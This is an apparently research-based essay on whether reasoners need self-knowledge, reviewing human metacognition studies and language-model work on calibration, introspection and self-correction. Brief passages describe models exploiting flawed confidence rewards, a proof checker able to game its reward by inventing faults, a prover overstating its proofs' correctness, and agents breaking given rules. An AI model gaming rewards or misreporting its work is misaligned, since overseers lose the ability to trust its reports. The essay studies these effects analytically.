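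In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure called choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

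The cord problem is the most relevant case for whether reasoning needs a self-model, because people solved it but were wrong about how. They used the hint but had no correct record of using it. They still knew that they had found a solution, and they could test it by swinging the cord. The shoppers and the people judging faces had little at stake and no right answer to find, so their mistakes are weaker evidence about reasoning. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people are much more accurate when they report what they are attending to as they work than when they later explain why they did something. A self-model may therefore be quite accurate about the steps of a problem but inaccurate about where an idea came from.

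### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that doing a task well often takes the same knowledge as telling whether one has done it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write bad sentences and fail to notice that they are bad. If this is right, a good reasoner needs to learn little more to assess their own reasoning accurately.

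Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In one logic test with 45 students, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of 20 questions correctly but had answered 9.6. The top quarter estimated their score at 14.0 and scored 16.9. In another experiment, a short lesson in logic helped the weakest students recognise how badly they had done.

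Much of this pattern could appear even if nobody had any insight into their own performance. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, underestimate themselves by about 23. The errors are unequal because the shared guess is too optimistic. Kruger and Dunning replied to an early version of this objection that a purely statistical effect would produce errors of similar size at both ends, but that reply doesn't account for shared optimism.

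Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that this kind of guessing wouldn't produce. If less able people have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered, and the line relating ability to self-estimates should bend. They found neither pattern in 929 people who took an intelligence test. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that they converted people's self-ratings to IQ scores in a way that may have produced this result. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* defends the original explanation by arguing that an artefact should affect autistic and non-autistic people equally, whereas the autistic people judged themselves more accurately. But the artefact would be smaller in a group less inclined to call itself above average.

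The best way around the problem is to collect a confidence rating for each answer instead of a single overall guess. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 with a confidence rating after each. People who solved more puzzles were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (the correlation between d′ and meta-d′ was 0.66). But their meta-d′/d′ ratio, which adjusts for skill, was no higher (the correlation was −0.13, compatible with zero). The weakest solvers were also less confident than the strongest, as they should have been. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) found the same for factual knowledge in a test of 537 British adults on biology and probability.

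Kruger and Dunning were therefore partly right. Skilled people recognise their mistakes better because they have more information. There is little evidence that they use that information better, so skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at judging one's reasoning. However, meta-d′ was close to d′ for most of the people solving puzzles, which means their confidence reflected nearly all the information behind their answers.

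### Metacognition and learning

The strongest evidence that self-assessment matters comes from education, where people can act on it. A student who realises that she doesn't understand a chapter can reread it before the exam. Dent and Koenka (2016), in *The Relation Between Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Achievement Across Childhood and Adolescence*, combined many studies and found an average correlation of 0.20 between metacognitive processes and achievement. Another meta-analysis, Ohtani and Hisasaka's *Beyond Intelligence* (2018), found that metacognition still predicted academic performance after controlling for intelligence. *Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance* describes a study that followed young adolescents over time and also found that metacognition made a contribution partly independent of intelligence.

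A correlation of 0.20 is modest, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in achievement. Individual studies also disagree widely. *Cognitive control and metacognitive awareness* cites one that found no relation with university grades and another in which metacognitive awareness explained 31% of the variation.

Part of the reason is that education researchers use much broader measures than meta-d′/d′. Some use questionnaires about study habits, which might mostly measure conscientiousness. Others observe performance; the test in *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report*, for example, covers planning and spotting errors during a task as well as judging how well it went. A student could have an excellent meta-d′/d′ ratio but never use that insight to decide what to study, or could plan very well with only average insight into single answers.

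Correlations also don't show that metacognition causes the better grades. An experiment in *Study Efficacy and the Region of Proximal Learning Framework* (Kornell and Metcalfe, 2006) gives better evidence. People learned more when they could control what they studied. Some of that benefit might come from knowing which material is easy for everyone, which isn't self-knowledge. But the result suggests that people's judgements about their own learning are useful when they can act on them, which they couldn't do in the experiments with dots.

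Even the people who assessed themselves least accurately in the laboratory still had plenty of self-knowledge. The prefrontal patients' ratio on the dot task was 0.46, well above zero, and they judged their own memory normally. D.B. was wrong about his guesses, but he knew he had trouble seeing on one side. These cases show that people can lose much of their insight into one kind of judgement and still be good at making it. The cases don't show how someone with no self-model would reason, and such a person could hardly have followed the instruction to rate her own confidence.

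## Does good calibration require knowledge of oneself?

Calibration requires much less self-knowledge than it seems to. It seems to require a lot because a calibrated reasoner's confidence matches how often it is right, which is a fact about the reasoner. This suggests that the reasoner must know how reliable it is before it can choose the right confidence level.

The argument that good calibration requires self-knowledge fails when the uncertainty comes from the world. If someone predicts that a fair die won't land on six, she should be five-sixths sure, and she can work that out from the die alone. The argument is more plausible when the uncertainty comes from the reasoner's own limits. The product of 17 and 24 is certainly 408, so someone who is only 80% sure of it is allowing for her own mistakes. Even then, she may need to know very little about herself.

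### A calibrated lookup table

Suppose a program gets 90% of type A questions right and 40% of type B questions. It stores those two numbers in a table and reports them as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, though it never checks its work or monitors how it reaches an answer.

If a self-model is any representation of a system's own abilities that it uses to predict itself, the table barely qualifies. Its numbers describe this program, because they would become wrong if a programmer made it better at type A. But the table contains nothing about how the program works or why type B is harder, and a developer could have measured the numbers and typed them in. So calibration requires a self-model only if two numbers are enough to make one. Even then, someone could build a capable system that meets this requirement but is ignorant of its own nature.

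The table is also not very good at finding the program's mistakes. The Brier score measures this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. As Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain, the score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated confidence is from the actual success rate. The refinement part measures how mixed the right and wrong answers are among those with the same stated confidence. If the two types of question are equally common, the program could score as follows:

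| Reported confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for everything | 0 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 80% for A, 60% for B | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| 90% for A, 40% for B | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To move from the first row to the third, the program must be able to distinguish type A from type B and have its success rate on each. To move beyond the third row, it needs information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones within a type. Self-knowledge can help more there, but calibration doesn't require it.

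### Why scoring rules reward calibration

A program can also learn the numbers in its table from the Brier score. If its true chance of being right is p and it reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Once the program has chosen an answer, only the second term depends on the confidence it reports, and that term is smallest when q = p. On type B questions, its expected score is 0.24 if it reports 40% and 0.49 if it reports 90%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Training on one pushes confidence towards the true success rate, provided that the program receives feedback on which answers were right.

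Ordinary training of reasoning models doesn't encourage good calibration, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty in both cases. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

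With the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can reward deliberate mistakes. An answer honestly given with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

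Damani and colleagues also trained a separate network to judge the answers of the ordinarily trained model. This reduced the calibration gap to 0.07, nearly as low as the gap for the model trained to judge itself. The separate network began as a copy of the same pretrained model, so it wasn't fully independent, but it had not produced the answers.

### Calibration from feedback alone

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the process it forecasts. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the sequence of events and the forecaster chooses a method. If the forecaster can randomise, it can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the actual frequencies in the long run, whatever sequence Nature chooses.

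Randomising is necessary because a predictable forecaster can be exploited. Suppose an opponent who controls the weather makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The 2022 paper *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* describes a remedy in which the forecaster might toss a coin to choose between announcing 30% and 60%, and the opponent has to decide on the weather without seeing the result.

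The theorem still applies if "it rains" is replaced with "the solver's answer is right". A bookkeeping program that never sees the questions could therefore attach calibrated confidence to any solver's answers, even if the solver's abilities changed unpredictably, as long as the program learned after each answer whether that answer was right. The theorem guarantees calibration only with this feedback and only over the long run.

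Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of a forecaster's expertise. For the same reason, it is a poor test of self-knowledge. They also give a simple way to use feedback without discarding what a forecaster knows, which is to replace each forecast with how often the event has happened so far when the forecaster made that forecast. If a solver has been right 40% of the time when it said 70%, it should now say 40%. Over time, this removes the calibration part of the original Brier score, but it can't be relied on to separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the solver already did.

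A defender of self-models could fairly call a running record of one's successes a self-model, but the record is no richer than the lookup table, and someone else could keep it in a notebook.

### Calibration as a by-product of pretraining

Throughout pretraining, language models get feedback on each prediction from the next token in the text. The usual training objective is a proper scoring rule. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor is approximately calibrated if no simple adjustment to its predictions would improve such a score much.

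*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses this result to argue that calibrated language models need a kind of self-prediction. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time on questions where its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. It could improve its training score by making that answer less likely. But it might phrase the answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. That estimate is about the model's own future output, but not about whether that output is correct.

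They tested the idea by asking each question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered immediately were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion weights. They then trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose spread the add-on predicted well were better calibrated.

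This is the best evidence that calibration can involve a self-model, but Nakkiran and colleagues rigorously proved only one of the three steps in their explanation. Researchers also had to calculate the confidence from 50 answers, so the model might not be able to state it.

Pretrained models lost this calibration when they used chain-of-thought reasoning on school maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin, so they were underconfident. This fits the explanation, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its answer at the start. A model can therefore reason its way to the right answer without the self-prediction that would have made it calibrated.

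### Hard questions and questions that are hard for oneself

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early study at Anthropic of whether models can predict their own success. The researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Models trained on trivia could also partly predict their success on arithmetic and code, but their estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

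Kadavath and colleagues saw that a model might do well at this by learning which questions are hard in general. A quiz player who says she probably won't know the name of a medieval Bulgarian tsar may just know that few people do. But if she has studied Bulgarian history, she needs to know what is hard *for her* to make an accurate prediction. Her knowledge of her own performance is privileged if an outside observer who sees the same question lacks it.

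To separate the two, they compared two models of the same size with different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only Model B got right. Model B gave itself 48% on its own questions and 41% on Model A's. So the models had some information about their own strengths, but not much.

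Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, later trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. When the judge could see the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, because Qwen knew more of the subject matter.

When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, Qwen lost that advantage and the two models predicted about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama scores about 78% on this exam, so always predicting that Llama would succeed would probably have been about as accurate.

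A different comparison avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the past answers of eight models, then measured how often it gave a right answer from Llama3-70B more confidence than a wrong one. It did so 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama's own untrained confidence. Part of the difference comes from training, but the small model also beat predictors trained separately on each target model. In one version, removing the target model's name lowered the small model's accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. So information about a particular solver is useful even when it is held in a separate model.

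The small model's confidence was less accurate on a new set of trivia questions, where its calibration gap was 0.105. Using outcomes from 5% of the new questions reduced the gap to 0.031. As with Foster and Hart's method, a little feedback removed most of the calibration error, though the predictor had no access to the solver's internal states.

### Twenty models with much the same sense of difficulty

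Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it.

Moran and Whiting then took questions that one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it could not, and checked whether the confident model did better. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on factual questions from the SQuAD benchmark and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. On the factual questions, even this small correlation disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A weak model that usually predicts failure and a strong one that usually predicts success will produce some correlation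 even if neither can distinguish the particular questions it can answer from those it can't.

An apparent exception was another mathematics benchmark, where a correlation of 0.072 persisted between equally accurate models. Nearly all of it came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant correlation. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it first and then reported the result. This is a good way to find out whether one can solve a problem, but it doesn't require a stored model of one's abilities. It is also of little use in deciding whether the problem is worth the effort of trying.

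The shared sense of difficulty wasn't very accurate either. On the SQuAD questions, the correlation between the difficulty the models expected and the actual difficulty was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out questions that nearly all the models got right, that nearly all got wrong, or that the models were nearly unanimous about being able to answer.

Each model gave a single yes-or-no answer, which hides small differences in confidence. The models may also have had information that they didn't put into their answers. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple program that counted features of a model's written reasoning, such as uses of "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own verdicts did. So models could have self-knowledge in their internal states even if their answers don't show it.

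### What internal states add

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question, before it answered, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the answer would be right. They then tried to predict the same model's success from a *different* model's activity. If a model has privileged self-knowledge, its own activity should give better predictions.

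Across all questions, model A's own activity did not consistently predict A's success better than model B's activity did. But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions. Signs in B's activity that B will succeed are therefore good evidence that A will too, which can hide any private information A has. They call this the agreement confound.

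To remove it, they tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now gave predictions that were about 5% better on factual questions but no better in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers of the network, which fits the idea that it comes from whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. In mathematics, the structure of the problem may determine how hard it is for every model.

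The 5% is smaller than it sounds, because it is a share of the remaining distance to perfect prediction, not five percentage points of accuracy. In one of the larger gains for a model called Gemma, a ranking based on its own activity placed a question it would get right above one it would get wrong about 53% of the time, while the best outside model was at chance, or 50%. The test also handicaps the outside model, because any sign of its own success now points to the wrong prediction, so part of the advantage may come from the outside model being misled.

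Most of these models had only seven to nine billion weights. A model with 32 billion showed a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets, but frontier models are probably much larger. Size alone may not help. Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller ones, although they couldn't rule out a small improvement.

Some evidence also suggests that training can increase self-knowledge. The 2026 paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, in experiments by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple cases. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changes its behaviour, so its predictions partly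 describe the model as it was before that training.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily high accuracy can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the paper's trivia questions correctly. When asked separately whether it knew each answer, it was right 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.7% it would have scored by always saying yes.

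They then used ordinary trivia to train smaller open models to judge their own knowledge. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate, one model improved from 0.29 to 1.02. In another test, they first taught a model made-up facts, and the trivia training also improved its judgements of whether it knew those facts. A general sense of which questions are hard is less likely to explain this improvement, because the facts existed only in the researchers' dataset.

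### When it pays to know what is hard for oneself

A solver that succeeds and fails on the same questions as everyone else can be well calibrated just by knowing what is hard in general. Self-knowledge helps only where solvers differ, and how much they differ depends on the task. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in which exam subjects models found hard was specific to a model, compared with as much as 97% for whether agents broke the rules they had been given while carrying out tasks. A model can therefore do well at predicting which exam subjects it will struggle with by describing a typical model, but the same strategy could go badly wrong when it predicts its own conduct as an agent.

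Even on ordinary questions, using the differences between solvers can produce more correct answers. Suppose two solvers each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 100. Of the remaining 200, each solver gets a different 100 right. A dispatcher that assigns questions by general difficulty will still get about 800 right. If each solver could predict exactly which questions it would get right, the dispatcher could get 900. An advantage as small as the one in Gemma's internal activity would gain fewer than half of those extra 100 correct answers.

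A solver far more capable than all others might need self-knowledge more than weaker solvers do. Its training text would mostly describe what people and weaker systems find hard, so it might give up on problems it could solve. It could still learn whether it can solve a problem from its past results or by attempting it, but past results help little with a new kind of problem, and an attempt may take a lot of time or computation.

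## What does a reasoner need in order to correct its own mistakes?

A solver that can't predict which questions it will get wrong might still catch its mistakes afterwards. To do this, it has to be good at judging work, but it usually doesn't have to know that the work is its own. Knowing this matters mainly when the solver decides how much to trust its own approval of an answer.

### Four steps

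Self-correction means finding and repairing errors in one's own output without outside feedback. A reasoner has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error, repair it, and decide whether to keep the repair. Suppose a student works out the cost of 12 tickets at £15 each plus an £8 booking fee, and writes 170 + 8 = £178. She detects an error when she notices that 170 isn't divisible by 12. She locates it in the multiplication, repairs it to get 180 + 8 = £188, and keeps the new total.

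A teacher marking the student's work could do all of this in the same way. The student may have a small advantage in finding the error if she knows she often makes mistakes in her times tables and checks them first, but a teacher who has marked her homework for a year also knows to look there.

Self-knowledge is more useful in the last step. When the student's first and second answers differ, she has to choose between them, and it helps to know how reliable her first attempts and her corrections usually are.

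### When revision helps

Suppose a solver gets a share p of its answers right at the first try. When it revises, it spoils a share a of its right answers and fixes a share b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Revision helps if the solver fixes more answers than it spoils, which means (1 − p)b > pa, or

b > pa / (1 − p)

If a solver gets 80% of questions right at first (p = 0.8) and checking makes it change 5% of those right answers to wrong ones (a = 0.05), it has to fix more than 20% of its wrong answers (b > 0.20) for checking to improve its score. On 1,000 questions, it starts with 800 right answers and loses 40 of them. If it fixes 30% of its 200 wrong answers, it gains 60 and finishes with 820. If it fixes only 10%, it gains 20 and finishes with 780.

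The condition gets harder to meet as the solver improves. At p = 0.95, with the same a, the solver would have to fix 95% of its mistakes to break even, and the few mistakes a strong solver makes are probably hard to find.

Revising repeatedly doesn't get around this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if a and b stay the same in every round, accuracy converges to b/(a + b), whatever the starting accuracy. The solver that fixes 30% of its mistakes would approach 86%, and the one that fixes 10% would fall towards 67%. Yang and colleagues had eight language models answer and revise for five rounds, and the formula fitted the results closely.

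Rough estimates of p, a and b can therefore help a solver decide whether to revise. These are facts about the solver, so a small self-model is useful here. But a developer could also measure the three numbers and switch revision off when it does harm.

### Early failures

Language models in 2023 often became less accurate when they revised their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options in that test look relevant, and the request to review its answer may have led the model to switch to one of them.

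The formula makes GPT-4's result less surprising. A model that starts at 95.5% accuracy will score lower if it changes more than 4.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it fixes every mistake.

Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Other gains came from poor first prompts. In one writing task, the revision prompt contained a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear. When the first prompt made the requirement clear, the model scored 81.8%, and revising lowered this to 75.1%.

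Majority voting made better use of the extra computation than debate did. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each maths problem for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, they got 83.0% of the problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right, without requiring the model to judge its work.

These models are old, and developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards right answers. A solution that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as one that was right throughout, so this training can teach the model to recover. Imitating polished answers would rarely teach this, because they seldom contain a mistake and its correction.

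### The blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply to test whether it matters if the model treats the error as its own. In one condition, the user asked for 1 + 1 and suggested that the answer was 3. In the other, the model's reply began with "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. Other items used longer maths problems, some with actual errors made by language models.

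Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its success rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so these models failed to fix most of the errors in their own replies that they could fix in a user's message.

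Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the knowledge needed for the correction was already there. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it.

If anything, this counts against the idea that self-correction needs a representation of the work as one's own, because the models corrected errors better when the text was labelled as someone else's. In two models with seven or eight billion weights, Tsui also found that internal activity differed between the two conditions, and that shifting it towards the "user" side made a model correct more of the errors in its own reply. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

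However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. An error in the user's message is followed by a fresh reply, while an error in the model's reply leaves the model partway through a text that it would normally continue. Tsui acknowledges that he couldn't vary these two factors separately, and he limits his claim to the model's role in the conversation. The models also hadn't written the planted errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or missed them for other reasons.

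Every test item contains a planted mistake, so the 89.3% figure measures improvement in fixing wrong answers, not whether the model leaves right answers alone. A word that made a model doubt everything would do very well on this test but could also make it change many right answers to wrong ones in ordinary use.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in several collections of them. The median example had none in the ordinary instruction data, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning models' output. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning models' output, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of these examples weren't about maths, though the test was mostly maths. This suggests the model learned a general habit of going back over what it had written.

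Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the network's internal state, which either grows or fades as the model writes more. A number called the spectral radius, ρ, measures which of these happens, and they claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word like "Wait" triggers a correction when the relative size of its effect on the internal state is greater than

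(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1.2, the threshold is about −0.09, so any word should remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" in this range, the only range where they say the blind spot exists. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite inequality, that the effect must be *smaller* than the threshold. They explain the difference between the two conditions by treating the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as an internal disturbance, but in Tsui's experiment both errors were fixed text. The explanation from training data is much better supported.

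### Recovering in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the first model finish without telling it about the change. All seven sometimes recovered, including five that their developers hadn't advertised as reasoning models.

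One problem gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.2 times her normal pay, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 first used 1.5 to get a rate of $15, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and changed the rate to $12. To make this correction, it had to compare the solution with the problem, but it didn't need any information about itself.

Recovery varied widely. On school maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.0% without an inserted error to 10.8% with one, Llama 3.3's fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and R1's fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The average loss excluding R1 was 61.6 percentage points. Silver and colleagues showed that the ability is common, but most of these models still missed most of the errors. An inserted error is probably also easier for a model to notice than one it makes itself.

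Silver and colleagues also ran a version in which a different model had written the opening. This made little difference for most of the models. Llama 3.3, for example, recovered to 43.1% from altered versions of its own openings and 46.4% from altered versions of the other model's. But QwQ, an early reasoning model, reached 66.4% with its own openings and only 24.0% with the other model's. Silver and colleagues think QwQ began checking itself only when the text was in its usual style. This sensitivity to its own writing looks more like a habit triggered by a familiar style than knowledge of who wrote the text.

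### Reflection after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning, with remarks such as "let me double-check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this further reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, marked each candidate answer, and counted everything after the first as reflection.

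More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what they should do if the purpose is to catch mistakes.

Reinforcement learning did little to make reflection more useful. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after such training, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3. They also trained small models on examples in which reflection had fixed a mistake. Whatever the share of such examples, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed at around 4% to 6%.

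These results may be compatible with R1's impressive recovery from planted errors, because the two studies measure different things. If a model notices in its third line that it has misread the question and fixes this before reaching an answer, Kang and colleagues count the correction as part of the first try. Better first answers could therefore come partly from better self-correction along the way.

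A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy can also matter more than it seems to. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so reflection had been preventing about a fifth of the mistakes it would otherwise have made. But stopping early saved 29.9% of the tokens.

### Work without an answer key

A maths problem offers more ways to notice a mistake, such as putting the answer back into the equation, than open-ended work does. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, without copying any from published tests. Language-model judges identified the failures, and each model then explained what had gone wrong and tried again.

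The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The models retried only the questions that had failed, so they couldn't spoil any good ones, and the rise implies that they fixed about 27% of the failures (b ≈ 0.27). But when a retry failed, it had the same kind of fault as before 85.4% of the time. The judges had already detected the faults, and the models had written down advice to themselves, so the models' difficulty was mostly in fixing the faults. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

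Newer models still have trouble with this kind of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee. That overall result doesn't show whether the models failed to notice their mistakes or noticed them and couldn't fix them.

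Without an answer key, a model also has to rely on its own taste in the last step of self-correction, choosing between drafts. If it overrates its first draft, it will reject a better second one. It might do this because it recognises and favours its own work, or simply because it has poor taste. A designer with poor taste will make an ugly chart and then judge it better than a good one, even if she has forgotten which chart is hers. Kruger and Dunning made the same point about grammar. To find out which explanation is right for a given model, someone would have to disguise its drafts, for example by having another system rewrite them in a different style, and check whether the model still prefers them.

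### Training a model to check its own proofs

The most successful example of self-correction with a published method is a mathematical system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the researchers first trained a checker. It reads a problem, a proof and a marking scheme, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Human experts had scored the proofs used to start the training, and the checker received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

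A checker could earn the full reward in this scheme by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the model to review the checker's reports too, and rewarded the checker for finding real faults. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then trained a model to write proofs, with the checker's score as its reward. This model could improve a proof when the checker pointed out a fault. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker could easily find a flaw. To fix this, they changed the reward to 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the model describes the proof's faults accurately whenever it gives itself the right score, the rewards are:

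| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model now gets some reward for reporting that a proof has failed and none for claiming that the proof is correct. It gets the most reward if it finds the faults early enough to repair them.

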